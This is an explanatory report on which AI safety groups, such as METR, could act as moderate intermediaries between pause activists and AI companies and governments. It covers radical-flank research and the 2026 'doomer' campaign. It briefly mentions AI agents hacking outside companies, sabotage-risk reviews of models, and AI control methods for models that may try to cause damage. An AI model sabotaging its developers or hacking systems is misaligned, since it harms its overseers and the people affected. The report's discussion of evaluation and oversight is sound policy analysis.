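# Which AI safety organizations could act as moderate intermediaries with AI companies and governments

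## What a moderate intermediary does and how to judge one

AI safety organizations work to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes serious harm. Some test models for AI companies or check the companies' safety claims. Others write policy papers, draft bills or gather experts' signatures. A few campaign publicly to halt or ban the development of more advanced AI. PauseAI and Stop AI are the best known of these pause activists, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, has similar aims.

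Only a few people could grant what these groups want: the leaders of the frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models, and the officials and legislators who can bind those companies. These elites have little reason to negotiate with pause activists. A frontier company that halted would lose its next product, and it is hard to see what a compromise on a halt would look like. Elites may still want the pressure to ease, and may look for someone else to talk to. A moderate intermediary is an organization that shares some of a movement's aims and that companies or officials are willing to bargain with. Whether AI safety has one depends on the records of particular organizations.

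### The radical flank effect

Sociologists have studied a related question for half a century. In 1975 Jo Freeman described revolutionary groups in the women's movement as a "radical flank" that made other feminist organizations look respectable. Herbert Haines later coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical groups help or hurt its moderate ones.

In the positive form, the moderates gain. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The moderates can become more appealing, because they look reasonable next to the radicals. They can also gain leverage, because a company that fears the radicals will concede more to the moderates than it otherwise would.

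In the negative form, moderates lose support because dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone who shares their cause. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) call this guilt by association in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They add that a movement's opponents can cause it by persuading the public that the two factions are the same. Critics of AI safety groups could use "doomer," a pejorative for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe, in this way.

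The positive form, in the version that matters for bargaining, requires a moderate group that elites will deal with. Baron and his coauthors describe the office supplier Staples, which agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring a paper producer's forest pledge while a more confrontational group, the Rainforest Action Network, protested at its stores. Without Greenpeace, Staples could only have given in to the protesters or waited for the protests to end. A frontier company that faces a demand to halt and has no one else to negotiate with has the same two options, and will presumably choose to wait.

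### Three studies, and what they measured

In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, Haines asked whether the rise of Black militancy in the 1960s frightened outside donors away from moderate civil rights organizations. According to Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), Haines's book ranked seven organizations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical, and traced what each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources such as foundations, churches, corporations and government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, while the income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' funding.

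The data are poor. Morgan complains that 46 percent of the income figures are estimates or missing, and that Haines never makes clear how he chose the seven groups. They don't include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, even though much of his argument rests on their militancy. Better records would not have settled the direction of causation either. Moderates sometimes prosper first, and radicals then turn to harsher tactics to win back attention, but the income records would look much the same whichever came first.

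Simpson and his coauthors avoided this problem by inventing the groups. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The experimenters varied the first group's demands and tactics independently but kept the description of the moderate group the same. The first experiment, with 1,116 people, concerned animal rights. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics, such as dousing meat trucks with blood, and 5.01 when the other group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the second experiment, on climate, with 1,656 people, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both gaps are about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small.

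Radical demands affected attitudes to the moderate group much less than radical tactics did. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels either within a year or over fifteen years. The difference in demands had no significant effect on any measure of attitudes to the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements. They also concede that their design favors a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other, when the contrast was fresh.

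Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) examined the question using a real protest in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample shortly before and after the protest, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for the moderate environmental group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, according to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an earlier account of the same surveys.

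That rise alone is weak evidence, because the COP27 climate summit was under way at the same time. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also tended to warm to Friends of the Earth. They did not tend to become more supportive of climate policies, so a moderate group can apparently gain supporters without its cause gaining any. The link between awareness and policy support was slightly negative, but not statistically significant.

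Other studies have found less evidence of the effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on 8,001 French citizens, in which extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group, and they reduced support for climate policies. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 participants. One increased support for moderates, while the other only reduced support for radicals.

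The effect of radical groups on moderate ones also seems to depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,376 German news articles and some 225,000 reader comments. Heavy coverage of the disruptive group Last Generation was associated with friendlier treatment of the moderate Fridays for Future in articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with more hostility in comments at right-leaning outlets. These patterns did not hold over longer periods. The American experiments had found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, so the question is open, but the German result is a reason for caution about expecting a positive effect in a polarized capital.

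A larger problem is that none of the three studies measured whether officials or companies became more willing to accept a moderate group as a negotiating partner. Haines counted donations, and the other two studies asked members of the public how they felt. A frontier company's chief executive could be indifferent to a four-point rise in a nonprofit's popularity. Haines comes closest to addressing this, because he also argued that Congress passed laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 amid a racial crisis, and that these laws met the moderate organizations' older demands. But that argument relies on timing and covers only a handful of statutes.

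### Why a company would bargain

Evidence on the elites' side is thinner and mostly theoretical. Baron, Neale and Rao model two companies that compete to work with a cooperative activist group. The group can take only one partner, and a confrontational group then campaigns against the other company. In the simplest case, each company offers a concession worth

x = r + h

where r is the reward from working with the cooperative group (its expertise, say, or its endorsement) and h is the harm that the confrontational campaign would do. The more frightening the radicals, the more the moderates can extract. When the researchers had online participants play the roles, in a dispute over internet privacy, those playing companies did offer more as the threatened harm grew. Payoffs drove their offers, and their impressions of the activists mattered little. This is leverage at work, with appeal playing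 almost no part. But these were people in assigned roles, not executives, and Baron and colleagues say outright that they meant the experiment to calibrate the model and not to test it.

The model also assumes that a company that signs with the cooperative group escapes the confrontational campaign. An actual intermediary would have to secure that protection, because real activists aren't bound by the model's rules. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, until 2009, but in 2004 a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, attacked two of the company's California restaurants.

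An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a concession, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, would cost a frontier company 10. Pause activists are pressing for a law that would cost the company 100, and they have a 30% chance of success.

| What the company does | Cost of concession | Expected cost of pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no deal | 0 | 30% of 100 = 30 | 30 |
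| Makes a deal that cuts the chance to 10% | 10 | 10% of 100 = 10 | 20 |
| Makes a deal that leaves the chance at 30% | 10 | 30% of 100 = 30 | 40 |

The deal saves the company 10 if the intermediary can bring the chance of success down to 10%, and wastes 10 if the intermediary cannot affect the pressure at all. With these costs, the deal breaks even if the intermediary cuts the chance by ten percentage points. The threat also has to be serious to begin with. If the activists had started with a 5% chance, removing the threat entirely would have saved only 5, so no deal could have been worth its cost.

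An intermediary that offers something useful of its own changes the company's calculation. If having outside testers find flaws is worth 15 to the company, it gains by letting them in, whatever the activists do. But the company then had reason to hire the testers anyway, so it is not obvious that the safety movement has gained anything.

An intermediary might lower activists' chance of success in two ways. It could persuade them to ease off, or the concession itself could satisfy the legislators and voters whom the activists need, so that fewer people listen as the protests continue. The second route requires no influence over the activists, and it fits Haines's reading of the civil rights laws, in which officials met moderate demands while the militants carried on. It looks like the more promising route for AI as well, because an organization that has kept well away from pause activists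 is in a poor position to persuade them to ease off.

A deal can also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita (2005) modeled negotiations between governments and terrorist organizations, a much harsher setting, so only the logic carries over. In his model, moderates accept concessions and leave, extremists take control of what remains, and the organization grows more militant. Governments still make concessions because the former militants help them against the holdouts. No AI safety group has comparable help to offer. If a bargain split the movement and left its angrier members in charge, the company in the example might face a 35% chance instead of 30% and pay 45 in all.

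### What "moderate" means

Much of the confusion comes from the word "moderate," which people use to describe at least four things about a group: its demands, its tactics, its confidence in its views, and who is willing to talk to it.

Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* classifies groups as radical or moderate by how legitimate outsiders find their objectives, rhetoric and tactics. On this view, the same group can be moderate to a company's safety team and radical to a Senate office.

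Within AI safety, the most direct discussion of what moderates do is *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research nonprofit Redwood Research. He sorts people by the policies they pursue. Moderates look for fairly cheap changes that AI companies could make, and try to get those companies to spend slightly more on safety. Radicals seek costly restrictions on how anyone develops AI; his examples are PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He admits that he mostly equates being a moderate with working with company staff, and that someone could instead press governments for very mild rules.

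One reader replied that moderation in policies differs from moderation in attitudes, meaning how certain people are of their assumptions and how seriously they take informed opponents. A person could join a PauseAI protest and still care what thoughtful defenders of Anthropic's strategy think. Conversely, someone can expect catastrophe but ask only for small changes because nothing larger is achievable. An intermediary needs moderate policies, or there is nothing to bargain over. Moderate attitudes help it get a hearing, but they don't make a request to shut down any more moderate.

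A group can have radical demands but moderate tactics. PauseAI calls for a halt but relies on lawful protest and persuasion. Stop AI, which has turned to civil disobedience, is radical in both demands and tactics. If the experiments by Simpson and his coauthors carry over to AI, PauseAI should do little to improve the public standing of more moderate groups, because radical demands alone had little effect.

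One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that the word "radical" implies that the people it describes have overestimated the danger, since few would call it radical to stop a technology that everyone agreed was about to kill them. The complaint is fair, because a moderate, for bargaining purposes, is someone whose requests elites can imagine granting, and elites can be wrong about what the situation requires.

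### The three tests

Three tests follow, and the account of each candidate ends with a verdict on all of them.

**Credibility** is whether elites take the organization seriously enough to deal with it. The best evidence is what they do, because praise is easy to give and counts for little. A company shows trust when it gives a group access to an unreleased model or changes a plan after talking to it. A government does so when it appoints the group's staff, pays for its work or writes its proposals into law.

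GreenBiz, a business publisher, set a precedent for this kind of scoring when it surveyed its panel of 3,200 firms about environmental groups and rated each group on credibility and influence. Businesses put the Environmental Defense Fund among their "Trusted Partners." The Rainforest Action Network had a middling credibility score but still landed among "The Uninvited" because of its aggressive campaigns, which shows that companies can believe what a group says and still not want to work with it.

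Each organization should get two credibility scores, one with companies and one with governments, because the same behavior can raise one and lower the other. Years of confidential work inside a frontier company may earn the company's trust but make a legislator wonder whose side the group is on. Sponsoring a binding law may raise the group's credibility with governments and lower it with companies. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, which a negotiator needs to know.

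**Distance from pause activists** covers demands, tactics, and shared people or money. The public seems to react mainly to tactics. Companies probably care more about demands, since a halt would cost them the same however it was requested, though no experiment on executives confirms this.

Shared funding is the hardest thing to judge about an intermediary. Many AI safety groups draw on the same few donors, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has roots in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good using evidence and reason. Environmental groups have shared funders too. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund, and businesses continued to treat the two very differently. So shared funding need not damage a moderate group's standing with companies. But opponents can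 use suspected ties against a group, as when critics of PETA suggested at congressional hearings that it supported a periodical affiliated with the Animal Liberation Front. Such suspicions are sometimes reasonable. In Baron's experiment, participants who played the cooperative group did pass resources to the confrontational one to make the threat stronger.

An organization with no ties to pause activists is safest from guilt by association but least likely to persuade them to accept a bargain, so more distance from them is not always better.

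**Ability to deliver restraint** has two senses, and an organization can have one without the other. The first is the ability to get a company to slow, withhold or change a model, or submit to an outside check, when it would not otherwise do so. The second is the ability to get activists to ease off in return.

With companies, it is hard to show that an intermediary secured a step the company "would not otherwise take." Companies rarely explain why they delayed a model, and they have commercial reasons to describe ordinary caution as a concession. Promises are even weaker evidence. *Concessions and Protest Demobilization* (de Vogel and Sun) studies autocracies, where rulers often go back on promised reforms once protest has died down. In its model, a promise weakens protest because moderates value the promise itself while radicals value only reforms that actually happen, so the two groups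 can no longer coordinate. An intermediary that accepts a frontier company's pledge as enough would be making the same mistake as those moderates.

Closeness to companies can weaken this ability even when it gives access. Shlegeris grants that moderates may become too friendly to AI companies, though he thinks that arguing with well-informed staff also keeps him honest. A commenter argued that the better you know people, the harder it is to see them as doing harm, and that this is how regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. Another commenter asked for concrete successes and was told that AI companies were researching AI control (methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to) and were planning to some extent to adopt it. That is real influence on what companies study, but it falls well short of getting a company to hold back a model it wanted to release.

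## How the "doomer" label limits who is acceptable

David Sacks has been the most prominent person in American AI policy to treat moderates and radicals as one group. A venture capitalist, he was President Trump's "AI and crypto czar" until 2026 and still advises him. He blames the push for tougher AI regulation on what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex." To the extent that officials believe him, an organization can lose its standing in Washington even if it has never asked for a pause in AI development.

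### The billion-dollar network

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that wealthy donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American result. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping hundreds of nonprofits, university labs and blogs concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. By her account the largest donor "by far" is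 Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

The billion-dollar figure depends heavily on one organization, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt wrote on X that two earlier tallies, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the institute's $665 million. Adding it gives her totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, roughly half of which is the institute's money. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, later arrived at $5.9 billion over six years, but it also counted spending on lobbying and left-of-center political causes.

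Whatever the right total, Sacks needed to show that the money changed public opinion, and Weiss-Blatt's work doesn't support that claim. A summary of a post in her newsletter, *AI Panic*, describes years of "human extinction" narratives that failed to resonate with the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports similar research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Weiss-Blatt also describes safety groups' later switch to messages that work better, which Sacks could cite in reply. But his complaint was about warnings of "Godlike" AI, and public worry about jobs could have arisen without billionaires' funding.

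### The White House changes course in May 2026

For more than a year the administration had treated AI safety as an obstacle. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Then Anthropic gave about 50 companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. According to the column, officials discussed an executive order that might lead to formal government review of new models before release, although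 Trump had revoked a Biden order on safety testing on his first day back in office. It also reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the renamed institute early access to their models. Fortune reported in June that the government had put export controls on Anthropic's latest models and that the company had shut off all public access to them.

The people who had been warning about such models gained little from this. The administration had already tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not amend its contract to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of cloaking itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. The government kept defending the designation in court while some officials worked to get Mythos into more agencies.

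Officials had come to accept a central claim of AI safety, that some models need checking before release, because of what one model could do. They may adopt an intermediary's policies and still not welcome its staff.

### The campaign of September 2026

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, according to Fortune's report on Coxon's resignation. AI agents had recently hacked several outside companies, and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for slower development.

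Trump responded on September 14. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax," and on social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Two days later, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

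The following week, a memo began circulating in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families," a jab at the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the network. Much of the case against him concerned his family. His sister Daniela is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds," without directly tying Amodei to any of them.

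The "doomer" label evidently depends only partly on what a person asks for. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had asked for a slowdown, as Amodei had, but Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism." Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil.

On September 21 the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, extended the attack to evaluators and researchers. Its report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI safety to the "counter-disinformation" field, whose members it accuses of censoring conservatives on social media. It warns that the same kind of experts now want to supervise AI, especially through evaluators working inside AI companies.

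### From views to funders to staff

Sacks and his allies point out that certain donors believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They then attribute that belief to everyone those donors fund, and to anyone who works or once worked for a recipient. They rarely show that an organization wants a pause.

Humans First is a good example because its politics should have protected it from the "doomer" label. Its leader, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Trump ally who helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. In May 2026 the group published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. White House officials were discussing something similar that month.

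But Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit whose early money came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some Trump allies therefore suspected Humans First of being a fake grassroots group. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes an outlet called The Dossier, argued that its backers had merely repackaged an existing product. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, that Humans First had already separated from the center when she arrived, and that she had taken none of his money. A think tank with a current grant from such a donor will find it even harder to escape suspicion than Kremer, a January 6 organizer whose group's former parent no longer receives his money.

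Critics apply the same reasoning to journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and other outlets and pays their salaries, partly with money from Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* presents the reporters' stories as amplifying the donors' concerns. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traces the funding to Moskovitz and stresses his large donations to Democrats. Readers may well want to know who pays a reporter, but the funding doesn't show that the reporter's stories are wrong, let alone that the reporter wants to halt AI.

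Critics object to Aviv Ovadya without citing any donor. Ovadya advised OpenAI on a program that paid for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online objects that in 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account without banning it, such as delaying his posts or making people answer questions before they could read them. It adds that he was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created a dashboard that falsely labeled many Americans as Russian bots. A conservative may have good reason to dislike all of this, but none of it concerns slowing AI down.

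Critics now apply the label to established institutions too. The foundation attacks the evaluator METR over its chief executive's politics and its work with the RAND Corporation. A former defense official told Fox News that RAND's Jason Matheny is central to the "Doomerism community."

Some critics connect the movement to violence instead of money. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among the industry insiders who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers." The Inquirer reports that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction. This may be the most damaging use of the word, because the moderates in Simpson's experiments benefited from a contrast with harsher tactics, and people who believe there is only one group won't see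 that contrast.

### Which ties are real

Many of the funding ties are real, and reporters had documented them well before Sacks raised the subject. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* recounts that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, an October 2023 post, quotes Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Center for a New American Security and other think tanks. Open Philanthropy also paid for staff in congressional offices. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found them in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had chosen to look into AI. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers complained that the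 money was skewing how policymakers discussed AI, which is a fair worry about any donor that provides so much of a field's funding.

The critics are also right that there are ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors, and Karnofsky now works there. The Foundation for Freedom Online complains that investors in AI companies also support the institutions that assess those companies. This is the critics' strongest point, and it needs an answer whether or not anyone uses the "doomer" label.

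But a financial interest in Anthropic is more likely to make a group go easy on Anthropic than to make it want to shut AI companies down. Some people inside the movement share the critics' worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, told the Inquirer that there is a real risk of safety advocates being "too cozy" with AI companies.

Sacks connects the two accusations by describing the warnings as a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a company's allies frighten legislators into passing rules that favor it. This theory is coherent and might explain a group that asks for rules Anthropic could easily meet, but it can't explain PauseAI, whose demands would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. The theory therefore doesn't support treating the two kinds of group as one, as the "doomer" label does.

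Critics also infer too much from an organization's funding, since a grant from Open Philanthropy is poor evidence that the recipient wants to halt AI development. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By the critics' reasoning, OpenAI belongs to the "Doomer Industrial Complex," yet it is among the backers of super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) that use "doomers" as an insult. The label also ignores Roytburg's distinction between organizations with ties to effective altruism that call for pauses and Open Philanthropy, which has taken a more technical approach and funded alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

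Hundreds of groups can share a donor and a vocabulary without taking orders from anyone. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suppose. Weiss-Blatt maintains that it is top-down rather than grassroots, but her map is evidence only of where the money comes from. Adelstein also argues that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it.

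The accusers also have political and financial ties. Schachtel is the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to Sacks, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The piece, by Philip Dowdell, identifies more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers." Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a critic of AI companies, so it isn't neutral either. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with a conservative institute to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties are worth knowing about, but they don't make the $5.9 billion figure false, just as a grant from Moskovitz doesn't make a safety study false.

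### What the accused reply

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. Two other replies may be right, but they don't address Sacks's complaint, which is about who pays for AI safety. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), cites the lives the movement's donors are expected to save.

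Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruist," and her brother Dario has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement. They still appeared in the memo. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, he was "a little too weird" for Trump. Critics cite Anthropic's early investors and Dario's brother-in-law, and denying membership doesn't change those ties. An intermediary that tries to stay acceptable by criticizing pause activists will probably have the same trouble, since its critics will still look at its list of donors.

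Groups that want to check OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be taking money from the companies' own staff. Pirate Wires (2026) estimates that if both companies go public at high enough prices, well over $100 billion in shares pledged to charity could become available to spend, much of it from employees worried about AI. The article is hostile and the sum depends on share prices, but the conflict of interest would be real.

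### Where the label fails

On September 29, fifteen days after Trump called the whole thing a hoax, his administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by six companies. Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic was one of the six. Axios had published its story about the memo five days before the announcement.

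So officials who use the label will still deal with people they apply it to, at least when those people have something the government wants, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A nonprofit with a good policy paper has much less to offer, and the label is likely to hurt it more. The agreement did not end the hostility. By October 9 Trump was calling AI holdouts "THE ENEMY," which drew criticism from the right in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

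Voters don't seem to share the administration's view of the danger. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They suggest that anti-AI feeling grew after the campaign began, though one poll can't show that the campaign caused it. The poll result is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding, because people can believe in the risk and still worry more about losing their jobs.

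People can agree about the risk without trusting those who warn of it. Singer cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with effective altruism's tenets support it, but people who know the tenets of a small philosophical movement are not typical of the public. A more useful poll would ask voters whether they would trust an AI safety group less after learning who funds it.

There is one small piece of evidence from an election. Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC that supports the AI industry, chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the attack boosted his campaign. But this was a crowded Democratic primary in New York City, where having an enemy allied with Trump's AI agenda is not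 much of a handicap, and the same attack might work quite differently in a Republican primary.

The evidence is mixed on whether the label deters legislators. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern. The label evidently did not deter Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee from introducing safety and transparency bills, which Trump officials then pressed them to weaken or drop. But Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarized the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. Nolan and Forlini report fears that the attacks on effective altruism could break up the emerging agreement on AI rules.

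A group with these ties also has critics among Democrats and on the left. One Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy." In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacks the movement from the left as a way for Silicon Valley's elite to justify hoarding wealth. A safety group could convince Sacks that it isn't radical and still look like a billionaire's project to critics on the left.

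Officials in London and Brussels show little sign of using the label. Britain has assigned several government bodies to check that AI models meet safety standards, which makes it difficult to dismiss testing there as a fringe obsession. In May, Trump's own officials were considering a similar process. In Europe, critics tend to suspect that warnings of extinction serve AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that company leaders gained from these warnings, which politicians and journalists found easier to relate to than statistical bias, and that European leaders later moved to water down the EU's AI Act. Among people who think this way, links to Anthropic would probably harm a group more than links to PauseAI.

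## METR: an evaluator working inside the companies

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access to its internal systems, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement to let METR examine a model's training. Few outside groups get that much access to a frontier company, and METR's critics say it was too close to the companies even before these agreements.

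### How METR came to review companies

METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organization in December 2023, according to METR's publication list, *Updates*. In September 2023, it had promoted "responsible scaling policies," under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. METR says many AI developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

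METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. That ban will matter more if those employees soon have enormous sums to give away. METR's donors are foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Britain's AI Security Institute also contributes, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

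At first METR mostly measured what individual models could do, often just before release. In January 2025 it argued that testing before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it. That October it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR admitted that its methods would not be reliable if a company tried to game the review.

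METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would assess whole companies periodically and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot early the next year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested models the companies were using internally and wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public version would include, but METR gave them no editorial control.

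### What Anthropic agreed to in October

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that this had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants such teams to have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, and to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI.

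METR may publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive material.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the reasoning. The company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. So Anthropic shows the information to evaluators, who tell the public their conclusions and share what evidence they can. For this to work, the evaluators must be both expert and independent. Anthropic takes independence to mean that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

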